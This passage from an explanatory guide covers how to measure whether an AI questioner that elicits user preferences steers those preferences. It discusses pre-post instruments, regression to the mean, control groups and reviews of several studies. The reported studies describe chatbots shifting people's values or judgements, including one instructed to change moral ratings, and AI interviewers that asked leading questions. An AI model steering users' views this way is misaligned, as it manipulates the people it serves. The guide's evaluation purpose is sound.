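Simulation can't estimate how many real people's views a questioner would change, by how much, or whether those people would still hold the new view a week later and be glad of it. If a questioner pushes simulated users' answers in one direction and the neutral questionnaire doesn't, a developer can reasonably send the questioner back for revision. But approving it for use requires measurements on real people, because a good result in simulation may only mean that the simulated users were harder to sway than real people, or objected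 where a person would have gone along.

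## Measuring preferences before and after the dialogue

Unlike a simulated user, Mara has no written profile for an evaluator to check her answers against. The nearest substitute is what she says when somebody other than the questioner asks. In pre-post measurement, the evaluator asks about the same preferences before and after the dialogue and compares the answers. Answers can change for several reasons other than steering, so the evaluator has to choose the questions and their timing with those reasons in mind.

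### Choosing the questions

The evaluator begins with the instrument, meaning the set of questions and the rules for scoring the answers.

| Instrument | Example for Mara | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Her position from 1 (convenience first) to 7 (privacy first) | Small shifts | What a 4 means in practice |
| Ranking | Privacy, convenience, price and safety in order | Priorities, since she can't put everything first | Shifts too small to change the order |
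| Choices between options | Whether to let a supermarket track her for 5% off | The decisions the assistant will make for her | Shifts that don't tip any of the choices |
| Values questionnaire | How much she resembles each of a series of described people | Broad changes in what matters to her | A narrow trade-off, such as maps against shops |

The instrument should match the profile's purpose. Mara's assistant will make decisions about her location, so a rating of the trade-off plus a dozen concrete choices would suit it. A system that builds a general picture of someone's values needs a questionnaire, usually the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its 40-item version can also be used to check simulated users. The revised version, which *AI and My Values* used in full, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, and respondents rate each item from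 1 to 6. But the questionnaire asks about broad values such as ambition, tradition and concern for others, so Mara's scores could stay the same even if she changed her mind about every shop in town.

One item is rarely enough to measure a change in preference. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people for their views on US defence spending before and after a chat, using a single eight-point scale. Among those who talked to a neutral chatbot, the average fell by 0.25 points, which wasn't statistically significant after correction. But the published percentages imply that 24 of them raised their rating and only 17 lowered it. For the average to fall that far, those 17 must have lowered their ratings by more than three points on average. Perhaps a few people misread the scale, as Wise and colleagues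 suspect of one participant in another group, but a single item gives no way to check.

It also helps to include questions that the dialogue shouldn't affect. Wise and colleagues asked about five other kinds of public spending and found that their chatbots' effects differed only on defence. For Mara, the evaluator could ask about her location, other personal data such as photos, and something unrelated, such as how she weighs price against quality. If her answer to the unrelated question changes as much as the others, she may just be tired or using the scale differently.

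### Asking again without repeating the question

If Mara answers the same question again twenty minutes later, she may remember that she said 4 and repeat it. Parallel forms avoid this by measuring the same thing with different items. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) split the 57-item questionnaire into three forms of 19, each with one item per value. One item is too few to score a single value well, so they scored only Schwartz's four broad groups of values.

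Rahman and colleagues first gave all 57 items to 100 people who had no dialogue. Scores on each short form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores on the whole questionnaire, but the forms' averages differed by up to 0.37 points on two of the four groups of values. If everyone had answered the first form before the dialogue and the second form after it, that difference alone could have looked like steering. They therefore rotated the forms so that each came first, second and third about equally often in every group of participants, and adjusted for any difference that remained.

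An evaluator of Mara's assistant could do the same on a smaller scale by writing 24 choices about sharing location, testing them on people who never use the assistant, and dividing the choices into two sets with similar average responses. Half the participants would get one set first, and half would get the other first. Parallel forms like these keep participants from repeating answers they remember, but the first questionnaire may still affect answers to the second in other ways.

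### When to ask again, and whether to ask for endorsement

The first follow-up should come straight after the dialogue, on a plain form that the questioner neither presents nor sees. The second should come after a delay fixed in advance, such as the week specified in the advance statement for Mara's assistant. An unrelated task between the dialogue and the first follow-up gives the conversation's influence time to fade, but it also keeps the evaluator from measuring the effect at its strongest.

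Participants may drop out when there is a long delay before the second measurement. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, retained 47 of 53 participants after two weeks and checked that the six who left had initial ratings similar to those who stayed. People also drop out during the dialogue. Of the 514 people whom Wise and colleagues recruited, 178 had connection errors, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. If the people who found the questioner pushy leave, the results from those who remain will make it look either gentler or more persuasive than it is. The evaluator should therefore report how many people left each group and what their initial ratings were.

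The question of whether Mara endorses a change should come last, because asking it tells her that she changed. Her answer also needs careful reading, since people readily defend preferences that aren't theirs. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which people picked their favourite jam, and experimenters secretly switched the jars. Participants then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A fluent explanation from Mara is therefore weak evidence that she endorses her new answer. It would be better to show her both answers, without saying which came first, and ask which one describes her. She should see the assistant's questions, and which way they lean, only after she has answered.

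### Why scores move without steering

Every instrument has some random error. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of people's scores and r is the correlation between two measurements of an unchanged preference, then individual changes have a spread of

$$s_{\text{change}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

The short forms that Rahman and colleagues made had an average reliability of 0.76. On a seven-point scale where scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, measurement error alone would give changes between the two measurements a standard deviation of 1.04. About a third of people would then move by more than a point even if their preferences stayed the same, and Mara's move from 4 to 6 would fall just inside the range that covers 95% of such changes. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with language models, used a more stable measure, with a correlation of 0.94 between the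 control group's opinions before and after. At that level, the standard deviation of changes falls to 0.52, and a two-point move would be very unusual. Adding items also improves reliability. Combining all three short forms raised it from between 0.66 and 0.84 to between 0.85 and 0.94.

Random error has no direction across a whole group, but it does among people with extreme scores. Some of those who score 7 really are at 7, while others are at 6 and happened to answer high. On a second measurement their average will fall. This is regression toward the mean. If m is the group's average and x is someone's first score, their expected second score is

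$$m + r(x - m).$$

If the mean score is 4 and the test-retest correlation is 0.76, people who first scored 7 will average about 6.3 the next time, even if the assistant has no influence on them. An evaluator who looks only at people who began at 1 or 2 will see them move towards privacy, and could easily blame the questioner. Regression to the mean can also hide the effect of a questioner that agrees with everyone, because it pulls scores back towards the middle while the questioner pushes people towards the extremes.

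In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot told to change their judgement. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it always pushed the rating in the direction that regression to the mean would move it anyway.

| Average rating | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
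|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The neutral row is weak evidence against regression to the mean because it averages high and low first ratings together, so regression in one would cancel regression in the other. As a rough check, suppose the group average is 5.4 and r is 0.8. Regression alone would then lower the high ratings to 7.07, which accounts for the whole immediate fall, but raise the low ratings only to 3.63, which leaves most of the rise unexplained. The true r may differ, and Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled regression out. A cleaner design would randomize the direction of the push, or compare people with others who gave the same first rating and talked to the neutral chatbot.

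The wish to be consistent can bias the answer Mara gives after the dialogue in two ways. She may repeat her first answer to avoid seeming fickle, which hides a real change. Or she may repeat what she told the assistant, which makes an answer distortion look like a change of preference. Parallel forms reduce the first problem. A delay, a different person asking and a promise that the assistant won't see the answer reduce the second.

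### The effect of choosing

Asking Mara to pick between two options may change how she values them, even if the questioner has no view about which is better. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004), people chose between two job offers. As they decided, they came to rate the features of the job they chose more favourably and those of the other job less favourably. This happened even when no single feature clearly favoured one offer.

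Varadarajan, Mahwish and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language*, repeated the task with 502 people. Participants first rated good and bad versions of four features: the commute, the holidays, the office and the salary. For the commute, for example, they rated 18 minutes and 40 minutes on a scale from −5 to 5, and said how much the commute mattered on a scale from 1 to 8. The strength of the preference was

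$$\rho_{\text{com}} = (\text{com}^{+} - \text{com}^{-}) \times W_{\text{com}}.$$

Company A offered the good commute and holidays, and company B the good office and salary. The score for A was therefore

$$\psi_A = \rho_{\text{com}} + \rho_{\text{vac}} - \rho_{\text{off}} - \rho_{\text{sal}},$$

which can range from −320 to 320, and B's score was the same with the signs reversed. The researchers also described a job's location as either near a fun mall or by a dull construction site, picked at random, to tempt some people away from the job they would otherwise have taken. After choosing, everyone answered the original questions again.

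The score of the chosen job rose by 25.6 points on average (standard deviation 38.4), which is small on a scale 640 points wide, but 77% of people moved towards the job they had picked. If Mara's assistant asks which she would give up, live bus times or a private location, she may then rate the one she keeps more highly. The assistant is steering people when it arranges the options so that most of them keep the same one.

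Choosing may not account for all of the 25.6 points, because the experiment had no comparison group that made no choice. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain how a choice can appear to change preferences that stayed the same. In the traditional experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and rate them again. Suppose Mara gives two apps a 6, although her real liking is 5.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and her second ratings will probably be closer to her real liking, so the chosen app's rating rises and the rejected app's rating falls. The choice didn't cause either change, but the experimenter could use it to predict the direction of each. Izuma and Murayama simulated this experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences, and the ratings spread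 apart just as the theory of choice-induced change predicts.

The remedy they discuss is a second group that rates the items twice before choosing. Choosing can't have caused any spread that appears in that group's ratings. Across four studies with adequate safeguards, the effect of choosing was 0.26 standard deviations (d), compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of experiments that mostly lacked them. Lee and Holyoak (2024) still call the spread of ratings after a choice highly robust, and the effect seems to be real, but an evaluator should expect the smaller size. Varadarajan and colleagues offered everyone the same two jobs and didn't select pairs with equal scores, so this error should matter less in their experiment, but measuring how much less would require a group that answered twice before choosing.

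Evaluators can make the same mistake when they group people by what they said in the dialogue. People who told the assistant that privacy mattered most to them will tend to rate it higher afterwards than before, even if the dialogue had no effect, because their remark was another measurement of a preference they already had. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer.

### What happened when three chatbots recommended nothing

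Rahman and colleagues used the three forms of their questionnaire to test whether talking to a chatbot changes people's values when the chatbot isn't trying to change them. They recruited 200 US adults and registered the study's design in advance. In each of three phases, participants read a real request for advice, wrote at least 30 words of advice in reply, and completed one form of the questionnaire. One request came from someone deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner wanted to live. Another came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third came from a 23-year-old about to move away from a family that relied on him for rent and care.

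The groups differed only in the second phase. Three groups of 50 discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. Every conversation began with the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing, and continued for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The control group of 50 saw the same screen without a box to type in. They read a fixed text of about 350 words, assembled from the three models' answers, which restated considerations already in the request. Nobody had AI help in the third phase.

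The main outcome was personal focus. It compares openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, with conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST), which cover tradition, security and concern for others:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}.$$

The numbers reflect how many items each group of values has on a form. Zero means that someone gives the two sides equal weight.

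To measure what the conversations added, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from each dialogue group's change. With μ for a group's average, c for a dialogue group, B for the control group and p for the phase,

$$\tau_{c,p} = (\mu_{c,p} - \mu_{c,1}) - (\mu_{B,p} - \mu_{B,1}).$$

If people who talked to Mara's assistant went from 4.0 to 4.9 while a control group went from 4.1 to 4.4, the difference in changes would be 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points. The subtraction removes whatever moved both groups equally, including regression toward the mean and the effect of writing advice. Random assignment makes it reasonable to expect those effects to be equal in both groups.

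Immediately after the conversation, the shift towards personal focus was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing by the spread of scores in the first phase (0.84) gives d values of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. All three shifts were statistically significant, but they were too similar to tell the models apart. By the end of the third phase, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant.

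People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict whose preferences had shifted. Participants rated it on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, which together explained a statistically non-significant 7.5% of the variation in the shift. With 150 participants, the study could have missed a modest link. Even so, a developer relying on satisfaction ratings like these would have learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot steered people.

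### How far the result applies to value elicitation

Participants in this study advised strangers, and the models suggested what to consider. No model asked participants about their own values. A questioner that asks Mara about herself might have less effect, because she knows her own life and the questioner may introduce fewer ideas, or it might have more, because she has to put her own position into words. The study does show that people's reported values can change even when a model is instructed not to recommend anything, which is reason enough to test a questioner whose only safeguard is such an instruction.

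The conversation also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text. The shift might come from the exchange itself, from the extra time spent thinking about a conflict between personal and social interests, or from considerations that the live models raised and the fixed text left out. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the time and reflection it required.

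To correct for people who give high ratings to everything, researchers centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating across the whole form. But a centred score can fall even when the person's view hasn't changed. Suppose Mara rates ambition 3 and helping others 5, for an average of 4, and later rates both 5. Her centred score for helping others drops from 1 to 0, although she cares about it as much as before. Similarly, centred self-transcendence fell in the study's dialogue groups, but the raw scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 while average ratings rose. The drop in centred scores therefore doesn't show that talking to chatbots made people care less about others.

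This objection doesn't apply to the shift in personal focus, because the person's average is subtracted from both sides of the formula and cancels out. Given the formula's weights, more than half of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 centred points more than in the control group. Each form measures self-enhancement with only three items, so it would be worth repeating the study with a longer scale.

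The claim that the shift was "gone by the next task" also needs qualifying. The third phase took about six minutes and gave people a new request, which may have drawn their attention away from the earlier conversation. If so, the shift could have lasted longer in someone who kept thinking about the same problem. The dialogue groups' scores also fell by less than they had risen. They dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 points after the second phase, while the control group's rose by another 0.11. The control group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing between the groups.

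A follow-up that compared only averages would also have missed a later change. By the third phase, people's value profiles had become 8 to 22% less spread out in the dialogue groups and 12% more spread out in the control group. People in the dialogue groups differed less in how sharply they distinguished important values from unimportant ones, but they had not come to agree on which values mattered most. Nobody knows why this change appeared only after the conversation, so it needs replicating before anyone builds on it.

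Studies have found mixed results on whether ordinary conversations with a language model change people's opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* found that opinions shifted relative to a control group even when the model wasn't instructed to persuade. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) followed 266 people through discussions of 50 controversial topics and found that their opinions barely changed, whether they read fixed statements or talked to a standard or personalised chatbot. The chatbots' positions changed more, moving towards those of the people they were talking to. The two studies used different topics, models and measures, so an evaluator can't rely on either for an expected effect.

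### What immediate and delayed measurements support

An immediate measurement shows whether the dialogue moved people's stated preferences at about the time a system would record them. Only a delayed measurement can show whether the change lasts, but after a week it gives little evidence of how far off the profile was when the assistant first used it. The two measurements and the answer Mara gave during the dialogue together distinguish several cases. In the table below, "shifted" means moved further than in a suitable comparison group.

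| In the dialogue | Privately, just after | A week later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Not shifted | Not shifted | Answer distortion |
| Shifted | Shifted | Not shifted | A temporary preference change, or a wish to stay consistent with the dialogue |
| Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | A lasting preference change |
| Not shifted | Not shifted | Shifted | A delayed effect, or a difference in who came back |

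These readings apply to groups. For Mara alone, measurement error could produce any row.

A dialogue may have shifted a person's preferences even if they later return to where they started. In a later job-choice experiment, people repeated the task after six to eight weeks. Their preferences had returned almost to their original levels, but shifted again to support whichever job they chose the second time. If Mara's assistant interviews her every month, it could record the same temporary shift each time, and a questionnaire sent between interviews would not detect it. Some participants should therefore repeat the dialogue at the follow-up, with measurements before and after it.

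Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile collected right after a conversation with a language model may partly reflect priorities that the conversation made prominent. They suggest measuring preferences beforehand, asking independently, or asking again later. The simplest precaution for Mara's assistant is to treat her answer from the dialogue as provisional, ask her again in neutral words a week later, and store the second answer if the two differ.

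## Choosing control conditions

Suppose people who talk to Mara's assistant move, on average, from 4.0 to 4.9 on the seven-point scale. A group that only waits for twenty minutes moves by 0.1, a group that fills in a neutral questionnaire about privacy and convenience moves by 0.3, and a group that also explains its answers moves by 0.5. The assistant's effect is 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the control condition. All three figures are correct, but each control rules out different explanations for the shift, so the evaluator has to decide which explanations matter before choosing a control.

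What the subtraction removes depends on what the two groups have in common. As a sketch, the change after a dialogue is a sum:

$$\Delta = M + S + R + F + L,$$

where M is the effect of answering the same questions twice, S of thinking about the subject, R of giving reasons, F of questions fitted to the person, and L of the questioner's lean towards one side. The neutral questionnaire shares M and S with the assistant, so the difference of 0.6 contains R, F and L. Real effects don't add up this neatly, since a lean may work better on people who are also giving reasons, but the sum shows what each control leaves in.

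| Control | What the remaining difference means | What stays mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | The effect of the whole session | Time, effort, thinking about the subject, giving reasons, personalisation, lean |
| A chat with the same model about something else | The effect of discussing this subject | Thinking about it, giving reasons, number of questions on it, personalisation, lean |
| A fixed neutral questionnaire | What this questioner adds to asking about the same topics | Extra time, effort and questions, giving reasons, personalisation, lean |
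| A fixed "why?" after each answer | What the follow-ups add to giving a reason | Extra time and questions, personalisation, lean |
| A static text written by the AI | The effect of answering questions instead of reading | Time, effort, personalisation |
| A human interviewer | How the model compares with existing practice | Pace, number of questions, rapport, knowing who is asking, the human's own lean |
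| The same model with its emphasis reversed | The effect of the emphasis | Any difference in how easily people move each way |
| Questions from another person's interview | The effect of fitting the questions to this person | The oddness of questions that don't fit |

Some controls can hide the bias an evaluator is looking for. If the assistant always asks about break-ins and never about bus times, a static text assembled from its points will have the same slant. Both groups then shift towards privacy, and L cancels out. The same happens if the control group gets questions the assistant asked another person. A small difference from either control therefore doesn't show that the assistant's questions are neutral.

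### Building the comparison groups

An unrelated chat should use the same model and window, and last for about as many turns. Its subject needs some thought, because a conversation about holidays could easily turn to maps and location.

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for using a fixed questionnaire as a control. The researchers randomly assigned American homeowners to an AI-led interview about windows and doors or to a fixed version of the same guide, without follow-ups. Both groups used the same platform, spoke their answers aloud and took about 30 minutes, but the AI interviews still drew longer and deeper answers. Adjusting for that afterwards by comparing only people who said about the same amount would be a mistake. The questioner partly determines how much people say, so the adjustment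 would remove some of the questioner's effect. It is better to match whatever the designer sets in advance, such as topics, time and number of questions.

The fixed version also shows whether adaptive questions are useful enough to justify the risk of steering. Deng and colleagues built "digital twins", language models that answer in place of particular participants, and tested how well they predicted those participants' reactions to advertisements. Twins made from AI-led interviews did no better than twins made from fixed interviews. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* reports a similar result for 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up. Prediction accuracy was 0.402 using transcripts with adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 using those with four fixed follow-ups. If this holds for questions about values, a developer would gain little by accepting even modest steering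 from adaptive questions.

A static-text control matters most when the questioner also supplies information. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* compared a chatbot, human persuaders and a static text in an experiment on immigration with 838 Americans. Each moved people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions. Comparing the chatbot only with silence would have hidden the fact that reading could produce the same effect. All three were meant to persuade, unlike Mara's assistant, but the same mistake is possible with a questioner that mentions facts. The text should take as long to read as the dialogue takes to complete, which wasn't the case in Rahman and colleagues' advice study.

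Psychologists call the use of another person's questions a yoked control. The evaluator records what the assistant asked Tomas and puts the same questions to Mara in the same order. The number and topics of the questions stay the same, but none of them depends on her answers. Questions that refer to Tomas's answers, such as those beginning "You said you share nearly everything", must be cut or rewritten. One option is a template such as the elaboration probe of Barari and colleagues, which repeats something the respondent mentioned and asks them to say more. This restores a little personalisation but keeps the conversation intelligible. The evaluator should choose each donor (here, Tomas) at random from the whole group, because questions tailored to someone with Mara's starting position would partly fit her too.

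To reverse the emphasis, the evaluator first has to know what it is. Counts from the transcripts can show this. If the assistant usually asks nine questions about privacy risks and three about time saved, the reversed version asks three and nine. Suppose the original moves people by +0.9 and the reversed version by −0.1. Then

$$\text{emphasis} = \frac{0.9 - (-0.1)}{2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{common shift} = \frac{0.9 + (-0.1)}{2} = 0.4.$$

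Half a point of the shift depends on which side the questions favour. The other 0.4 is a shift towards privacy that occurs with either version. Thinking about one's location may be enough to cause it, or the reversal may have missed part of the lean, for instance in the wording. The neutral questionnaire helps separate these explanations, since it moved people by 0.3. Telling the model to favour convenience would be a poor way to reverse the lean, because the model could start arguing for convenience, which is closer to the positive controls used in persuasion research.

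Software can handle some of the matching. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform on which researchers can fix the wording of the main questions and leave only the follow-ups to a language model. The platform can also randomly assign respondents to versions that differ in wording or length. However, one component can rewrite a main question to include what the person said earlier, so the evaluator has to switch it off in any group that is supposed to get fixed questions.

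### What being asked does by itself

Even a neutral question can change what people do. In 1980 Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which callers asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity. Nearly half predicted that they would. When the charity rang a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Researchers now call this the question-behaviour effect. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that asking students whether they expected to vote raised turnout, but a later attempt to repeat this found no effect. Most estimates of the effect are far smaller than Sherman's, and reviews from 2015 and 2016 put the average at roughly 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations. Nearly all of this work concerns intentions and behaviour, so these estimates are only a loose guide to the effect of asking about values.

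Asking for reasons could affect attitudes more than asking for a bare answer, because it can bring new considerations to mind. Blumenau (2025) tested this in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* by having some respondents give reasons before they stated their opinions on six issues in UK politics. Giving reasons had very limited effects on how stable, polarised or coherent their attitudes were. This makes a fixed "why?" look fairly harmless, at least on political issues that people have heard argued before. The finding may not extend to bus timetables, which Mara may never have heard anyone argue about.

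The questionnaire before the dialogue also elicits people's values, and answering it may make them stick to their first answers. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found evidence of the opposite problem in two survey experiments. Asking the same people the same question twice produced larger effects, apparently because it let them revise their answer.

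In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that can detect either problem. It uses four randomly assigned groups, two of which skip the first measurement. The averages below are invented.

| Group | Measured before | Dialogue | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 4.9 |
| B | Yes | No | 4.1 |
| C | No | Yes | 4.5 |
| D | No | No | 4.0 |

Among people who answered the first questionnaire, the dialogue made a difference of A − B, or 0.8. Among those who didn't, the difference was C − D, or 0.5. The first measurement therefore increased the dialogue's effect by

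$$(A - B) - (C - D) = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3.$$

The first measurement alone raised the later answers by only 0.1 (B − D). The 0.5 figure is the relevant one for Mara, because nobody gives her a questionnaire before her assistant starts asking questions. If people had stuck to their first answers, A − B would have been smaller than C − D.

This design's estimate is noisier because it is built from four averages instead of two. Groups C and D also have no starting scores, so the evaluator can't tell whether people in them who began near the extremes moved further out. A smaller version gives the first questionnaire to everyone in the main study and adds two small groups without it, which can detect a large distortion but not a subtle one.

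### The Ohio State experiment

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) used several of these controls together in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. In December 2024, they recruited 2,243 US adults and asked them whether undocumented immigrants who meet certain requirements should have a way to stay in the country legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. These questions concern political opinions rather than personal values, but the AI interviewer still had to find out what people think and why, as it would when asking about values.

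Respondents landed at random in one of five groups, or arms. A "closed question" here means one with a seven-point scale for an answer.

| Arm | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Fixed follow-up | Answered it, then "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI follow-up | Answered it, then talked to the AI interviewer |
| AI first | Talked to the AI interviewer, then answered the closed question |
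| AI only | Talked to the AI interviewer |

Everyone then answered questions about personality and politics, and finally both closed questions. Participants in four of the arms were answering the closed questions for the second time.

The AI interviewer was instructed to ask at most three follow-ups, and not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths. It was also instructed to assess whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking, which is in tension with not leading them. In one published transcript, a respondent strongly disagrees that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay, and the interviewer raises possible exceptions in two of its three follow-ups. In another, the interviewer asks a supporter when they would not support it. Austin and colleagues found no indication of bias in either interview, and the questions do seem to challenge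 both sides. But repeatedly asking opponents about exceptions goes beyond recording their view.

An LLM judge found that the interviewer broke some instruction in about half the interviews, almost always by asking two questions at once. The judge flagged it for correcting respondents in about 6% and for pushing back in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. Austin and colleagues don't report a separate count of leading questions.

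The main results are below, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first two rows compare how many people gave a different answer the second time. The extremity rows show how much further answers moved from the middle of the scale.

| Comparison | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer: fixed follow-up minus closed only | 6 points (2 to 11) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Changed answer: AI follow-up minus closed only | 13 points (9 to 18) | 8 points (4 to 11) |
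| First closed answer: AI first minus the other arms | 0.35 towards support (0.13 to 0.57) | No effect found |
| Extremity: fixed follow-up minus closed only | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Extremity: AI follow-up minus closed only | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.09) |

The team preregistered the prediction that people who justified their answers would stick to them more, but they stuck to them less. These numbers come from a working paper whose latest public version is a conference draft from June 2025.

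### How much of the change came from the AI

The fixed "why?" separates the effect of giving a reason from the other effects of the AI follow-up. On immigration, giving a reason accounts for 6 of the 13 points of changed answers, and the rest of the follow-up accounts for 7. On tariffs, giving a reason accounts for 3 of 8 points, and the rest accounts for 5. So a little under half of the instability on immigration, and somewhat less on tariffs, would probably have appeared without an AI interviewer.

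Austin and colleagues do not compare the two follow-up arms directly. If the uncertainty is about the same as in their comparisons with the closed-only arm, the extra effect of the AI is between 2 and 12 points on immigration and between 1 and 9 on tariffs. These ranges are reasonable evidence that the AI follow-up had an added effect, but they are too wide to estimate its size precisely.

We also can't attribute all of the extra 7 and 5 points to personalised questions. People wrote more than twice as many words for the AI interviewer as for the fixed question, and gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Based on the published hourly pay, the AI follow-up arm took a median of about 12 minutes and the fixed arm about 9. The design does rule out the mere idea of talking to a machine as an explanation, because people in the fixed follow-up group were also told they would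 have a conversation with a chatbot. An arm with three fixed follow-ups, such as "Why?", "Can you say more?" and "Is there anything on the other side?", would have matched the number of questions and made the effect of personalisation much easier to isolate.

The polarisation result depends even more on the control. On immigration, the fixed question produced nearly nine-tenths of the AI's effect (0.057 of 0.064), and on tariffs it produced about half. The differences between the AI and the fixed question, 0.007 and 0.021, are well within the noise. Both of the AI's effects are also small. An effect of 0.064 is equivalent to a net shift of about six people in a hundred by one step outwards. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary from IDEA at The Ohio State University, the institute behind the study, reports the polarisation after AI interviews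 but omits the similar figures for the fixed question. The full results fit at least as well with the view that explaining oneself polarises people, if anything does, but a reader of the summary would naturally attribute the effect to talking to an AI.

The 13 points show that the interview changed people's answers, but they are not yet evidence of steering, because someone who moves from 5 to 6 and someone who moves from 5 to 4 both count as having changed their answer. Some people may have changed theirs because they had misread the question and the conversation clarified it.

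The shift of 0.35 in the AI-first arm has a direction, but the experiment has no control that can separate its possible causes. Nobody answered a fixed "why?" before seeing the closed question, so the shift could come from giving reasons, from the AI's follow-ups or from both. The closed question in this arm also had a special introduction that asked people to summarise their thoughts now that they had discussed the issue and thought it through.

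The shift may also have a more ordinary explanation. The closed question asks about immigrants who meet "certain requirements" without saying which. In several transcripts, the interviewer asks people what requirements they have in mind, and they mention things like a job or a clean criminal record. Having just named their own conditions, people may find it easier to agree. In that case, the interview changed how they understood the question without changing their view of immigration. The tariff question doesn't leave any conditions unspecified, which would explain why the answers to it didn't shift. This is a guess, but the team could test it by listing the requirements in the question.

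Dropout may also explain the tariff result. Only 84% of the AI-first arm completed the interview part, compared with 97% of the closed-only arm, and all the losses occurred on tariffs, the second topic. A "next" button that appeared too early almost certainly caused them. But people in the AI-first arm who left early never reached the closed tariff question, so their views are missing from the comparison.

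The experiment also contains three of Solomon's four groups. The AI follow-up arm is group A, the closed-only arm is group B, and the AI-only arm, which first saw the closed questions at the end, is group C. Group D, which is missing, would have answered the closed questions only at the end, without an interview. The first closed answers from the arms other than AI-only could substitute for it, if the personality and politics questions in between don't change people's answers. Austin and colleagues left the AI-only arm out of their analysis of closed answers, but including it may show whether answering the closed questions first changes the effect of the interview.

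Many studies of AI interviewers can't answer such questions. In the 2026 German study also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing*, participants talked to an AI about migration and then answered the migration questions from a national election survey. This is a sensible way to relate what people say in conversation to their survey answers, but given the Ohio State result on immigration, it would be risky to assume that they gave the same answers as they would have without the interview.

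### Matching a human interviewer

Comparing the model with a human interviewer seems the most natural test, but it is the hardest to do fairly. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview with either a small language model or one of two trained but non-expert humans. They analysed 41 interviews about how students ask for academic help. Both kinds of interviewer had the same guide, chat window and instructions, including one to avoid leading questions.

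| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The median interview times are nearly equal, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions. Suppose 10% of each interviewer's questions are leading. The AI would then ask about three leading questions per interview and the human between one and two, so people might shift twice as far with the AI even though its questions are no more likely to be leading. An evaluator who matched only the time would attribute the larger shift to the model's wording, when it came from asking questions faster.

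Part of the gap in the number of questions came from the guide, which allowed up to 44. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that maximum, so a lower limit on follow-ups would have reduced the average. But matching the number of questions would make the AI interviews too short. At the AI's pace, 14 questions would take about 12 minutes. If the AI waited as long as the humans did before each question, they would take about 20 minutes, still well short of the human interviews' 28, because people also wrote longer answers to the human interviewers. The evaluator could run one AI group matched on questions and another matched on time. If both shift people further than the human interviewers do, neither pace nor length is a likely explanation.

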